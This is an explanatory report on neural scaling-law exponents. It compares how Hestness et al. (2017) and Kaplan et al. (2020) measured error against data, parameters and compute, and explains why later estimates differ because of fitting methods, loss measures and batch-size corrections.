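# Scaling exponents in Hestness et al. (2017) and Kaplan et al. (2020), and why later estimates differ

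## What is a scaling exponent and how is one estimated?

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a neural network's error to the amount of training data, the number of adjustable parameters, or the computing power used in training. In most published scaling laws, the error falls as a power of one of these quantities, and the scaling exponent is that power. The larger the exponent, the faster the error falls as the quantity grows.

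The first widely used scaling exponents came from two papers. *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness et al., 2017) reports exponents from about 0.07 to 0.35 for how error falls with training data in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) covers only language models and reports exponents between 0.05 and 0.10. Later estimates are often larger and sometimes smaller. Two exponents can differ simply because they are based on different inputs, error measures or formulas.

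### Errors and inputs

The parameters of a neural network are the numbers that training adjusts. A training algorithm runs examples through the network, measures how wrong its predictions are, and changes the parameters slightly to reduce that error, called the loss. The training loss is the average loss on these examples. Because a large network can partly memorise them, researchers judge it by its average loss on examples held out from training. This is the test loss, or test error, which some papers call validation loss or generalisation error. The scaling laws discussed here describe test loss.

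The usual loss for language models is cross-entropy. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Cross-entropy is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that predicts perfectly scores 0, and one that always gives the right token a probability of one half scores ln 2, about 0.69. The same measure works for image classification. A network that assigns equal probability to each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, scores ln 1,000, about 6.9.

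Image researchers more often report an error rate. Top-1 error is the share of images whose first-ranked label is wrong, and top-5 error is the share whose correct label is not among the first five. Error rates and cross-entropy can change independently. For example, a classifier that gives the correct label a probability of 0.51 on every image and one that gives it 0.99 both have a top-1 error of zero, but their cross-entropies are 0.67 and 0.01.

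On the input side three letters recur. N is the number of parameters. Kaplan and colleagues count only non-embedding parameters, which leaves out the tables that turn tokens and their positions into vectors; other researchers include them. D is the amount of training data, in tokens for language models and in images for image classifiers. C is training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications. For language models a standard approximation ties the three together:

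C ≈ 6 × N × D

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. The forward pass takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more. A model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1.4 petaFLOP-days, the unit Kaplan and colleagues use for compute. If training repeats any data, D must include the repeated tokens.

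### The power law

The simplest scaling law is a pure power law:

error = k × input^(−exponent)

The constant k sets the height of the curve and the exponent sets how fast it falls. In a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor multiplies the error by a fixed factor, whatever the starting point. If ten times more data reduces a language model's loss from 4.0 to 3.2, the next tenfold increase reduces it to 2.56, and the one after that to about 2.05. Each step requires ten times as much data as the one before and reduces the loss by a smaller absolute amount.

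Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log(error) = log(k) − exponent × log(input)

which is the equation of a straight line. On log-log axes, where each equal step along an axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, a pure power law is straight, and the steepness of its descent is the exponent. In the example that is log10(4.0/3.2), or 0.097.

Hestness and colleagues include the minus sign in the exponent and report values such as −0.309, while Kaplan and colleagues write the loss as proportional to 1/X^α and report α as a positive number. Both sign conventions describe the same curves. This report uses positive exponents from here on, so −0.309 becomes 0.309.

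Small exponents are hard to picture, so it helps to convert them into the factor by which the input must grow to halve the error. Under a pure power law, that factor is 2^(1/exponent).

| Exponent | Input | Error measure | Study | Growth in input that halves the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.309 | images | top-1 error | Hestness and colleagues | about 9 times |
| 0.095 | tokens | cross-entropy | Kaplan and colleagues | about 1,500 times |
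| 0.0656 | words | cross-entropy | Hestness and colleagues | about 39,000 times |
| 0.050 | compute | cross-entropy | Kaplan and colleagues | about 1 million times |

When the exponent is this small, the third decimal matters. Hestness and colleagues round 0.0656 to 0.066 in their summary, which lowers the increase in data needed to halve the loss from 39,000-fold to 36,000-fold. Some of these figures are also extrapolations well beyond the data. The largest training set behind the 39,000 figure was only 400 times the smallest. Kaplan and colleagues give the example of doubling the number of parameters, N, which multiplies the loss by 0.95 because their exponent is 0.076.

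The exponents in the table for data, parameters and compute measure different things, so they shouldn't be ranked against each other, even when they describe the same family of models. Kaplan et al. (2020) fitted a separate law to each resource, on the condition that the other resources were not limiting performance. Compute tends to have the smallest exponent because an increase in compute is split between parameters and data. Since compute is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, a hundredfold increase in compute might allow only ten times the parameters and ten times the data.

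Exponents for cross-entropy and for error rate are also different quantities. The table's 0.309 for image classification is an error-rate exponent. When Hestness and colleagues scored the same classifiers by cross-entropy, they got 0.350. They caution against comparing the two exponents directly because the measures have different ranges.

Some papers also report an allocation exponent. The best model size grows as compute raised to this power, so developers can use the exponent to divide a compute budget between N and D. It can be large even when the loss falls slowly with compute.

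A second formula adds a constant:

error = E + k × input^(−exponent)

E is the loss floor, or irreducible loss, the part that no amount of scaling removes. Text has such a floor because more than one word can reasonably follow a given sentence, and image collections have one partly because some labels are wrong. Both founding teams accepted that a floor must exist, though they took their main exponents from the pure power law. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, write the version with a floor separately for N, for D and for compute. There is also a form with both inputs at once, which Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models in 2022:

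L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, α is the exponent for parameters, and β is the exponent for data. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, call this arguably the most popular form in current use. The floor in the formula makes the curve bend on log-log axes, so it has no single slope. Its local slope is the exponent of a pure power law that matches the curve over a short stretch.

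### From results to an exponent

Mlodozeniec and Frei divide the process into four stages: choosing a recipe for building models of different sizes, training the models, measuring each one's loss on held-out data, and fitting a formula to the resulting pairs of scale and loss. The number of pairs is often small. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found that those reporting the number of data points used from four to several hundred, mostly fewer than 50.

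A pure power law can be fitted by taking logarithms and drawing the best straight line through the points. Li and colleagues found this method very common but generally advise against it, because the logarithm changes the distribution of the errors and exaggerates those at small values. The method fails if the loss has a floor E, because the points fall on a straight line only after the right E is subtracted, and E is unknown. A program then has to search for all the constants together. The usual procedure scores each candidate curve by applying the Huber loss to the gaps between the logarithms of predicted and observed loss. The Huber loss squares small gaps but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so a few odd training runs have less influence on the fit. The search starts from many points on a grid and keeps the best result.

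Other curves may fit almost as well as the best one. On an artificial data set, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves whose fitting scores were both within 1% of the optimum. When extrapolated to 300 times the range of the data, the curves differed 74.6-fold in the compute they predicted was needed to reach a given loss. A published exponent therefore depends partly on the fitting procedure, which is hard to reconstruct for Hestness et al. (2017) and Kaplan et al. (2020). Li and colleagues list the curve-fitting method as unspecified for both.

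The data points come from one of two kinds of study. In a controlled scaling experiment, researchers train a family of models themselves and vary the scale, keeping as much else as they can fixed or retuning it at each size. Hestness et al., Kaplan et al. and Hoffmann et al. all worked this way.

A cross-model regression uses models that other groups have already published, with their scale and results either reported in the papers or estimated from them. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, plotted the error rates of published ImageNet models against computation on log-log axes and found a slope of −0.11, which is an exponent of 0.11. They express this as computation growing with roughly the ninth power of performance (1/0.11 is about 9). Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used 124 such models to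 estimate separate exponents for compute and data, along with a yearly trend for better algorithms. They needed the trend because newer published models tend to be both larger and better designed, so the regression has to separate the two effects statistically, whereas a controlled experiment can keep the design fixed.

### What learning theory predicted

Before 2017, theoretical results suggested exponents of 0.5 or 1 for data. Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto (1992), in *Four Types of Learning Curves*, derived how the error of an idealised learning machine falls with the number of examples. With noisy examples, they found an exponent of 0.5 for a deterministic machine. For a machine that predicts probabilities, they found that the error falls towards a constant floor, and the part above the floor shrinks with an exponent of 1. Without noise, the exponent was 1, or 2 in the special case where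 a whole region of parameter settings is correct.

Hestness and colleagues show in an appendix where the 0.5 comes from, using about the simplest learner there is. Someone flips a fair coin i times and takes the share of heads as an estimate of the probability of heads. The error is the distance between the estimate and the true value, 0.5. With two flips there are four equally likely sequences. Two of them (both heads, both tails) give an error of 0.5 and the other two give none, so the average is 0.25. For larger i the proof does the same thing in general: it lists all 2^i sequences, groups them by the number of heads and averages. The average comes to about

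1/√(2πi)

or 0.04 after 100 flips and 0.02 after 400. Four times the data halves the error, which is what an exponent of 0.5 means.

The same coin yields an exponent of 1 under cross-entropy. The lowest possible expected loss on a fair coin is ln 2, about 0.693. Near the true probability, the loss curve is roughly a parabola, so the excess over this minimum grows with the square of the estimation error. The error shrinks as 1/√i, so the excess shrinks as 1/i, and doubling the data halves it. For the fair coin, the excess is about 1/(2i), ignoring the remote chance that every flip lands the same way and the estimate gives the other side zero probability. Cho (2020) had considered the coin under this loss in *Scaling laws of recovering Bernoulli*, and Barkeshli and colleagues derive the same form, E + B/D, for a program that learns by counting which token follows which. The same learner with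 the same data can therefore have an exponent of 0.5 or 1, depending on the loss used to score it.

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, points out that the coin result follows from the central limit theorem and so holds for virtually any model with a fixed number of parameters and more data than parameters. Thompson and colleagues extended the argument to compute. If halving the error takes four times the data, and the network has to grow in step with the data, then training takes at least sixteen times the compute. The compute exponent is therefore at most 0.25, by what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

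Measured exponents for data are usually below 0.5, according to *Scaling laws literature review* (Villalobos, 2023), which covers dozens of papers. Hutter conjectures that explaining such low exponents requires data of unbounded complexity, in which there is always something rarer left to learn, and built a toy model of this kind. Its learner memorises the label of every item it has met and fails on every new one. If the items are like words, with the i-th most common appearing in proportion to i^−(a+1), the error falls with an exponent of a/(1+a), which is always below 1 and can be arbitrarily small. With a = 0.1, the exponent is about 0.09, close to the values for language models. However, Hutter chose the model for its simplicity and does not offer it as a description of a neural network.

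## What did Hestness et al. measure in 2017?

Hestness and colleagues at Baidu wanted to predict how much data and computing power it would take to improve on the best existing models. They varied the amount of training data, D, and recorded the lowest error they could reach at each amount and the size, N, of the network that reached it. Their exponents therefore describe scaling with D, with the best N chosen separately for each value of D. They did not fit a law for how error falls with compute.

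### The procedure

For each task, the team chose a network design that held, or had recently held, the best published result on a large dataset, and first reproduced that result. They then shuffled the dataset and split it into subsets called shards, each roughly twice the size of the last. The smallest shards might hold 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4% of the data, and the full range of sizes spanned two to three orders of magnitude. Shuffling makes a small shard likely to resemble the whole dataset, so the shards differ mainly in size. The team evaluated every model on the same validation set, which shared no examples with any shard.

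The team then removed regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising its training examples. The main technique they removed was weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero during training. Regularisation limits how much a network of a given size can learn, and the team wanted to see how many parameters a given amount of data needs. But the image classifiers still trained on randomly flipped and recoloured copies of the photographs, and the translation models kept dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step. The team also tried translation without dropout and found similar exponents.

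The team next searched for the best model size. On the smallest shard, they trained many versions of the network, varying the number of layers and units, and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. They also identified a best model for the largest shard. For the shards in between, they used the best size on one shard to guess a range of sizes for the next, and sampled candidates from that range at random. They usually grew the network in proportion to the data or somewhat more slowly. In most cases they also searched over the batch size (how many examples the network processes between updates) and the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters).

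The search takes a lot of compute, but it is needed because a network of fixed size eventually runs out of capacity, and more data then stops helping. In the speech recognition experiments by Hestness and colleagues, a network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, while one with 6 million kept improving until about 860 hours. Taking the best model on each shard removes these plateaus and leaves what they call a composite learning curve. The exponents they report are the slopes of these composite curves.

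The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time, and the longest training run lasted six weeks. On the largest shards of every task, the team ran into hardware limits, most often because the biggest networks no longer fit in a GPU's memory. This is probably why several of the curves stop well short of the full dataset.

### Image classification

The image experiments used ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The models were residual networks (ResNets), in which some connections skip over blocks of layers. ResNets came in five standard depths, from 18 to 152 layers. To get more model sizes, the team built versions with 10 to 200 layers and multiplied the number of filters, the pattern detectors in each layer, by factors from 0.0625 to 1.5. The networks had between 89,000 and 121 million parameters. The training sets had 1 to 800 images per class, or 1,000 to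 800,000 in total.

Much of that 800-fold range was no use for estimating the exponent. With fewer than about 25 images per class, the networks did roughly as well as random guessing, with cross-entropy around 6.9 or higher and top-1 error close to 99.9%. The power law starts only above that point, so the exponent was estimated from about 25 to 800 images per class, a 32-fold range (five doublings) covered by perhaps six shards.

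Within this range, the team also found an exponent of 0.488 for top-5 error, compared with 0.309 for top-1 error and 0.350 for cross-entropy. A 32-fold increase in data therefore reduces top-1 error by a factor of 2.9, cross-entropy by 3.4 and top-5 error by 5.4. The top-5 exponent happens to be near the 0.5 that learning theory gives for some idealised classifiers, unlike the top-1 exponent, so the gap between theory and experiment depends on the metric.

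A range this short also limits the precision of the exponent. If the measured top-1 error at one end were 5% above the trend (21% instead of 20%, for example), the slope between the two ends would change by 0.014, giving an exponent of roughly 0.295 or 0.323, depending on which end was off. The second decimal of 0.309 is therefore uncertain, and the third carries little information.

### Language, speech and translation

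Hestness et al. trained their language models on the Billion Word dataset, which Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues assembled from public English text and described in *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (2013). Removing duplicate sentences cut the collection from about 2.9 billion words to 829 million, counting the markers at the start and end of each sentence. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019), a follow-up by Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, three members of the Baidu team, gives the dataset's size as 768 million words or 3.48 billion characters. The word models used shards from 0.1% to 40% of the dataset, or under 1 million to about 310 million words.

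Two features of this setup limited what the models could learn. Chelba and colleagues had shuffled the sentences, so earlier sentences are no use for predicting the next one, and they warn that the dataset is unsuitable for testing models that use long contexts. Hestness and colleagues also reduced the vocabulary from about 793,000 words to the 10,000 most frequent to save computation, and replaced every other word with the same "unknown" symbol. If a low exponent arises because there are always more rare things to learn, as in Hutter's toy model, then merging the rare words could have changed the exponent, but the team did not test this.

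Hestness et al. compared two kinds of recurrent network, which process a text one word at a time and keep information from earlier words. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), with two or four layers, were the standard choice at the time. Recurrent highway networks (RHNs) do several layers of processing at each word. According to the main text, the loss of all these networks falls as a power law in the amount of training data, with an exponent of 0.0656, give or take 1%. But the appendix lists 0.066 for the LSTMs and 0.070 for the RHNs, a difference of about 6%. Halving the loss takes about 39,000 times as much data at an exponent of 0.0656, but about 20,000 times as much at 0.070.

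The character models were RHNs that predicted one of 98 letters and symbols at a time. They were trained on shards of 0.01% to 4% of the same dataset, or about 350,000 to 140 million characters. The team truncated sequences to at most 150 characters and aimed to count only the text that a model had seen. The exponent was 0.0936 with stochastic gradient descent, the basic training algorithm, and 0.0954 with Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each parameter.

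The loss falls much less along the two language curves than along the image curve, even though the language curves cover a wider range of data. A 400-fold increase in data lowers the word models' loss by about a third and the character models' loss by a little over 40%, whereas a 32-fold increase lowers the image classifiers' cross-entropy by 70%.

| Task | Networks | Training data | Error measure | Exponent for data |
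|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | ResNets | 1,000 to 800,000 images (power law above about 25,000) | top-1 error | 0.309 |
| Image classification | ResNets | same | cross-entropy | 0.350 |
| Image classification | ResNets | same | top-5 error | 0.488 |
| Language, by word | LSTMs | under 1 million to about 310 million words | cross-entropy | 0.066 |
| Language, by word | RHNs | shards of the same dataset | cross-entropy | 0.066 (text) or 0.070 (appendix) |
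| Language, by character | RHNs | about 350,000 to 140 million characters | cross-entropy | about 0.094 |
| Speech recognition | two LSTM-based designs | shards of an 11,940-hour collection | share of characters wrong | 0.299 and 0.296 |
| German-to-English translation | LSTMs with attention | shards of a set with about 130 million English tokens | share of tokens wrong | 0.128 |

The translation exponent is less certain than the others. Hestness et al. describe it as an approximate value, projected from the composite curve, because the error on the larger shards moved away from the line. When they instead kept the translation model at a fixed size and added a constant to the formula, they got exponents of 0.300 and 0.360.

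### The range from 0.07 to 0.35

The lower end of the paper's headline range is the word models' exponent of 0.066, rounded up. The upper end is the image classifiers' cross-entropy exponent.

The range leaves out the exponent of 0.488 for top-5 error, which would have extended it almost to the theoretical 0.5. Hestness and colleagues don't explicitly say why, but they treat top-5 error as an odd case. They observe that smooth power laws seem to depend on averaging a distance between each prediction and the right answer. Top-5 error is not a distance in the mathematical sense, because it only checks whether the right label is among five predicted labels. The fixed-size translation model, with an exponent of 0.360, also falls just outside the range.

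The range also mixes different error measures. The exponents for cross-entropy are about 0.07 for words, 0.09 for characters and 0.35 for images. The exponents for error rates are 0.13 for translation, 0.30 for speech and 0.31 for images (top-1 error). Images have a much larger exponent than text under both kinds of measure, so the choice of measure alone does not explain the spread. Hestness and colleagues attribute the spread to the task, and conclude that a better architecture or optimiser lowers the whole curve without making it steeper.

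The range 0.07 to 0.35 also does not describe the uncertainty of any single estimate. The paper gives a margin only for the word models (1%) and the speech models (0.7%), and both margins appear to describe how closely different architectures agreed. Neither shows how much an exponent might change if someone repeated the experiment with new shards, a different search or another fitting method.

### How fast the best model grew

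The same search produced a second family of exponents, which describe how the number of parameters in the best model grows with the amount of training data. A larger exponent means that the model needs to grow faster. Hestness and colleagues expected values between 0.5 and 1, for reasons given in the 2019 follow-up. The upper limit is 1 because if a model had to grow as fast as its training set, one might as well store the data. The lower limit draws on theoretical work suggesting that a neural network's capacity grows slightly faster than in proportion to its number of parameters. Even under the looser assumption that capacity grows with the square of the parameter count, the number of parameters must grow at least with the square root of the data.

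The measured values all lie in this interval. For images the exponent was 0.573, so ten times more data required a network about 3.7 times larger. Even the smallest training sets, with only a few thousand images, needed a network of at least 3.4 million parameters. For words the exponent was 0.69 ± 5% for both the two-layer LSTMs and the RHNs, so ten times more data required a network about 4.9 times larger. The four-layer LSTMs had an exponent of 0.78.

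These growth exponents are less stable than the exponents for error. Among the character models, switching from stochastic gradient descent to Adam raised the growth exponent from 0.78 to 0.92, and the best Adam-trained networks had 8 to 11 times as many parameters. The exponent for error rose only from 0.0936 to 0.0954. For speech, the team had trained too few model sizes to trust the growth pattern and reported no growth exponent in 2017. Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos later listed one of 0.54.

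Because data and parameters grew together, the loss can also be expressed in terms of the number of parameters. For the word models, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.0656 in the amount of data, while the best network size grew with an exponent of 0.69. Dividing 0.0656 by 0.69 gives an exponent of about 0.095 for the fall in loss with the number of parameters. This is larger than 0.0656 only because the network grew more slowly than the data. It also differs from the exponent for enlarging a network when data is plentiful, because each larger network here was trained on more data.

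### Three regions

Hestness and colleagues summarise their results with an idealised learning curve on log-log axes, divided into three regions. In the small data region on the left, the curve is flat because the model has too few examples to do better than guessing. In the power-law region in the middle, the loss falls in a straight line as examples are added. In the irreducible error region on the right, the curve flattens again as it approaches the loss floor.

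The evidence for the three regions is uneven. The image experiments show the first region directly, with near-random results below 25 images per class. But its boundary depends partly on the training setup. The team found that networks with badly chosen optimiser settings or starting values could do no better than guessing, even on training sets large enough for the power law. A better-tuned ResNet might therefore have started to learn from fewer images.

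Hestness et al. had seen the third region of the sketch only in toy problems, and they expected rather than observed it in real applications. Later researchers have nevertheless used the sketch as a working model. *Strategies and impact of learning curve estimation for CNN-based image classification* (2023), for example, simulates classifiers whose error stays at the level of guessing up to one threshold, follows a power law up to a second, and remains constant after that. Such a curve has a sharp corner at the second threshold, whereas a power law with a loss floor bends gradually, so its local slope begins to shrink long before the curve looks flat.

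The team fitted straight lines on the assumption that their data lay in the middle region. If a floor was already bending the curves slightly, the exponents they reported in 2017 are local slopes and would be smaller at larger scales.

### Retuning the largest models

The error curves began to bend on the largest shards. The word models' errors began to exceed the trend line at about 10% of the Billion Word dataset, and the character models' errors did so at about 2%. Errors in translation and in one of the two speech designs also moved off the trend on larger shards.

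Hestness and colleagues attributed the gap to the training setup. They argued that larger networks on larger datasets are harder to train, and that settings that work at small scale are no longer the best at large scale. When they searched for settings more thoroughly on the large shards, raising the batch size and learning rate usually closed a significant part of the gap, and the retuned word models ended up on the line or just above it. Small shards often needed smaller batches. The team also recommended the power law as a debugging tool, because a model that falls off the line probably has a problem that more tuning can fix.

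Later work on language models supports the part about batch size. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, which Hestness co-authored, found that the best batch size grows as a power of the amount of data and does not depend on model size. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained 3,700 language models and estimated the exponent at 0.571. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports a lower exponent, 0.46, and a weak effect of model size. Over the 400-fold range of the word shards, these exponents would make the best batch size between 16 and 31 times larger for the largest shard than for the smallest. The newer studies used transformers, so their numbers may not carry over to LSTMs, but a single batch size for all shards would clearly have been a poor choice.

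Modest tuning errors can affect an exponent as small as 0.066. In one experiment by Bergsma and colleagues on a 610-million-parameter model, with other settings unchanged, a batch a quarter of the best size raised the loss by 1.2%, and one eight times the best size raised it by 3.4%. If the loss on the largest word shard alone were 3% too high, the slope between the two ends of the curve would drop from 0.066 to about 0.061. The same error on the smallest shard alone would raise the slope to about 0.071.

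There is a good case for retuning, because the composite curve is supposed to show the lowest error that a given amount of data allows. If another batch size lowers the validation loss, the earlier result was too high. But it is hard to decide when to stop. The team searched harder when a result lay above the line and had less reason to when it lay on the line, which favours straight lines. This also makes a real bend hard to recognise, because a loss floor and bad tuning both first appear as results on the largest shards that lie slightly above the trend. The retuned word models that settled "at or just above" the line are compatible with either explanation.

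A comparison with other formulas would have helped to separate the two. In *The Shape of Learning Curves*, a review of research on how error changes with training data, Viering and Loog (2021) point out that Hestness and colleagues tested no alternative to the power law and did not analyse how well it fitted. They also stress how much tuning the result required at each data size. They make similar criticisms of Kaplan et al. (2020) and conclude that, on the evidence then available, the power law was only a good candidate for the shape of these curves.

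## What did Kaplan et al. measure in 2020?

Kaplan et al., a team from OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University, studied only next-token prediction in text, but they varied more inputs than Hestness et al. did. They changed the number of parameters, the amount of data, the number of training steps and the batch size, and fitted laws for parameters and compute as well as for data. All their exponents describe cross-entropy loss per token, averaged over a 1,024-token context.

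### Models, text and training

The main models were Transformers, the kind of network behind most current language models. Unlike an LSTM, a Transformer has direct access to every earlier token in its context, through an operation called attention that computes how much each of them should count towards the next prediction. The team estimated the number of non-embedding parameters as

N ≈ 12 × layers × width²

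where the width is the length of the vector that represents each token inside the network. N ran from 768 to 1.5 billion.

Leaving out the embedding tables changes the parameter count far more for small models than for large ones. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions, the tables hold about 82 million parameters in a network with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, or 5% of the total. In a network with one layer and a width of 8, they would hold about 410,000, while the formula counts only 768 parameters. Kaplan et al. left the tables out because models of different depths then fell on a single trend. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, later identified excluding them as a source of bias at small scale, and *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) adds the long warm-up as another.

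For a given N, the shape of the network mattered little. A network with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 had a loss within 3% of that of the one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. But loss falls so slowly with N that lowering it by 3% takes about 1.5 times as many parameters.

The team built the training dataset, WebText2, from web pages linked on Reddit, using only links with at least three "karma", a measure of users' approval. The dataset has 20.3 million documents and 22.9 billion tokens, of which the team reserved 660 million tokens for testing. For the experiments on dataset size, they trained models on subsets as small as 22 million tokens.

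A standard run lasted 250,000 steps with 524,288 tokens per batch, or about 131 billion tokens in total. This is nearly six passes over the full training text. The learning rate rose during the first 3,000 steps, a phase called warm-up, and then declined to zero along a cosine curve. Only the largest models showed any sign of overfitting on the full text, so the team treated the text as unlimited.

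### The separate laws for parameters, data and compute

The team fitted a pure power law to each input, under conditions meant to stop the other inputs from limiting the loss.

| Input | Conditions | Exponent | Loss after doubling the input | Loss after a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | full WebText2, training to near convergence | 0.076 | 95% | 84% |
| Data (D) | one large model, early stopping | 0.095 | 94% | 80% |
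| Compute, as spent | best model size for each budget, ample data, fixed batch size | 0.057 | 96% | 88% |
| Compute, corrected for batch size (C_min) | best model size for each budget, ample data, small batch | 0.050 | 97% | 89% |

The law for parameters is

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

which gives a loss of about 4.0 for a model with one million parameters and 2.3 for one with 1.5 billion. The constant is the number of parameters at which the loss would reach 1. It depends on how the tokeniser splits the text, so Kaplan and colleagues attach no fundamental meaning to it. They left two groups of models out of the fit: networks with a single layer, and the largest models, which had not finished training. Including them changes the result only marginally, they report. They also tested the models on books, Wikipedia and other web pages, and found nearly the same exponent each time.

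The data law comes from one network with 36 layers and a width of 1,280, or about 708 million parameters. Kaplan et al. trained it on subsets of different sizes and used early stopping, ending each run when the test loss stopped falling so that overfitting couldn't raise it again.

For compute, Kaplan et al. found the lowest loss that any model had reached within each compute budget. A small model can take more training steps than a large one on the same budget, so the best model size depends on the budget. The resulting exponent is 0.057. But all these runs used the same batch size, which wasted compute in some of them. Correcting for this gave an exponent of 0.050, and Kaplan et al. recommend the corrected law for predictions.

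Of the three exponents, the one for data (D) has the weakest support. Kaplan et al. report that the power law holds over six orders of magnitude for N and eight for C_min, but only slightly more than two for D. If the loss at one end of the range were 3% too high, the exponent for N would shift by about 0.002 and the exponent for D by about 0.006.

### Parameters and data together

Often both the model and the dataset are small enough to limit the loss. For such cases Kaplan and colleagues proposed a joint formula:

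L(N, D) = [ (N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D ]^α_D

Here α_N and α_D are the exponents for parameters and data, and N_c and D_c are constants. With unlimited data the second term vanishes and the formula reduces to the law for N, while with unlimited parameters it reduces to the law for D. The team chose the formula partly because it has these limits, and partly because changing the tokeniser should only multiply the loss by a constant. They also wanted the extra loss from limited data to shrink as 1/D when D is large, since the variance of a sample shrinks at that rate, but they call this argument more speculative.

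The formula fitted well except on the smallest subset, where one pass over the data took only 40 updates. The fitted exponent for parameters stayed at 0.076, but the one for data rose from 0.095 to 0.103. Most of the difference is probably because the 0.095 came from a single network with 708 million parameters, whose limited capacity makes its loss fall more and more slowly as the data grows. According to the joint formula, that network's loss should fall with an average exponent of about 0.093 between 22 million and 2.2 billion tokens, even though α_D is 0.103. The better-known 0.095 is best read as the slope for one large network, and 0.103 as an extrapolation to a network of unlimited size. With an exponent of 0.103, halving the loss takes about 840 times as much data, instead of 1,500 times.

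According to the joint formula, D has to grow as N^0.74 to keep overfitting at the same level, so a model eight times larger needs about five times as much data. Hestness and colleagues had found the reverse in their word models, where the best N grew as D^0.69, so the data grew as N^1.45, faster than the model. Kaplan and colleagues point out this disagreement but don't resolve it. The two teams asked different questions, though. Hestness and colleagues looked for the network that did best on a given dataset, and didn't use dropout for their language models. Kaplan and colleagues asked how much data a given network needs before overfitting becomes negligible, and used both dropout and early stopping.

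Hoffmann and colleagues later replaced the joint formula with a plain sum, in which parameters and data reduce the loss independently. In the 2020 formula, the outer exponent makes the benefit of more data depend on the size of the model. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi et al., 2026) found evidence of such an interaction throughout a grid of about 400 training runs. Adding an outer exponent to the sum, while keeping its loss floor, reduced prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 3 in most of its tests.

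### Correcting compute for batch size

The correction for batch size relies on McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*. At each step the training algorithm uses a batch of examples to estimate the direction in which to move the parameters. A small batch gives a noisy estimate. Doubling it then halves the number of steps needed, and the total compute stays about the same. With a very large batch the estimate is already accurate, so doubling it saves almost no steps and nearly doubles the compute. For a given target loss, McCandlish and colleagues describe the whole range with

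(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

where S is the number of steps, E is the number of examples processed, and S_min and E_min are the lowest values that can reach the target. The critical batch size is E_min/S_min. Training at this size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples.

Kaplan and colleagues measured the critical batch size for two Transformers and found that it depended on the loss and not on the size of the model:

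B_crit = 2 × 10^8 tokens / L^(1/0.21)

It roughly doubles each time the loss falls by 13%. The compute that a run would have needed with a very small batch is then

C_min = C / (1 + B/B_crit)

where B is the batch size actually used. At a loss of 4.0 the critical batch size is about 270,000 tokens, roughly half the standard batch, and C_min is 34% of the compute spent. At a loss of 3.0 it is about 1.07 million tokens, and C_min is 67%.

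The correction thus removes a larger share of the compute from weak models than from strong ones, so improving from one to the other appears to take a larger increase in compute. With the uncorrected exponent of 0.057, lowering the loss from 4.0 to 3.0 takes about 156 times as much compute. After the correction, it takes about 306 times as much, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.050. The correction accounts for the whole difference between the two published values.

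Later measurements cast doubt on the law for the critical batch size. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and separated the effect of model size from that of data. They defined the critical batch size as the batch size at which training needs 20% more data than it would with a small batch. It hardly changed when they enlarged the model and held the data fixed, even though a larger model has a lower loss. It did grow when they trained the same model on more data. Bergsma and colleagues also found that it grows with the amount of data, roughly as the square root, and that no single power law in the loss fitted all their models. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) reports direct measurements of the critical batch size during training. It starts near zero, rises quickly and then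 levels off, in much the same way for models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

The correction has a second problem. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) points out that the formula of McCandlish and colleagues implies that the most compute-efficient batch size is one. In practice, the best batch size with the AdamW optimiser is much larger. This may not matter much for C_min, because Bergsma and colleagues found only small differences in loss among small batches once they tuned weight decay.

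### Training curves and the compute exponent

A third formula describes how the loss of a model falls during training when data is unlimited:

L(N, S) = (N_c/N)^α_N + (S_c/S_min)^α_S

The first term is the loss that a model of size N would eventually reach, and the second is the extra loss that further training would remove. S_min is the number of training steps, adjusted to a very large batch size in a correction similar to the one for compute. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the curves after the warm-up and got 0.077 for α_N, 0.76 for α_S and about 2,100 for S_c. For a model with one billion parameters, the first term is about 2.35, and the second is about 0.31 after 10,000 corrected steps and 0.05 after 100,000.

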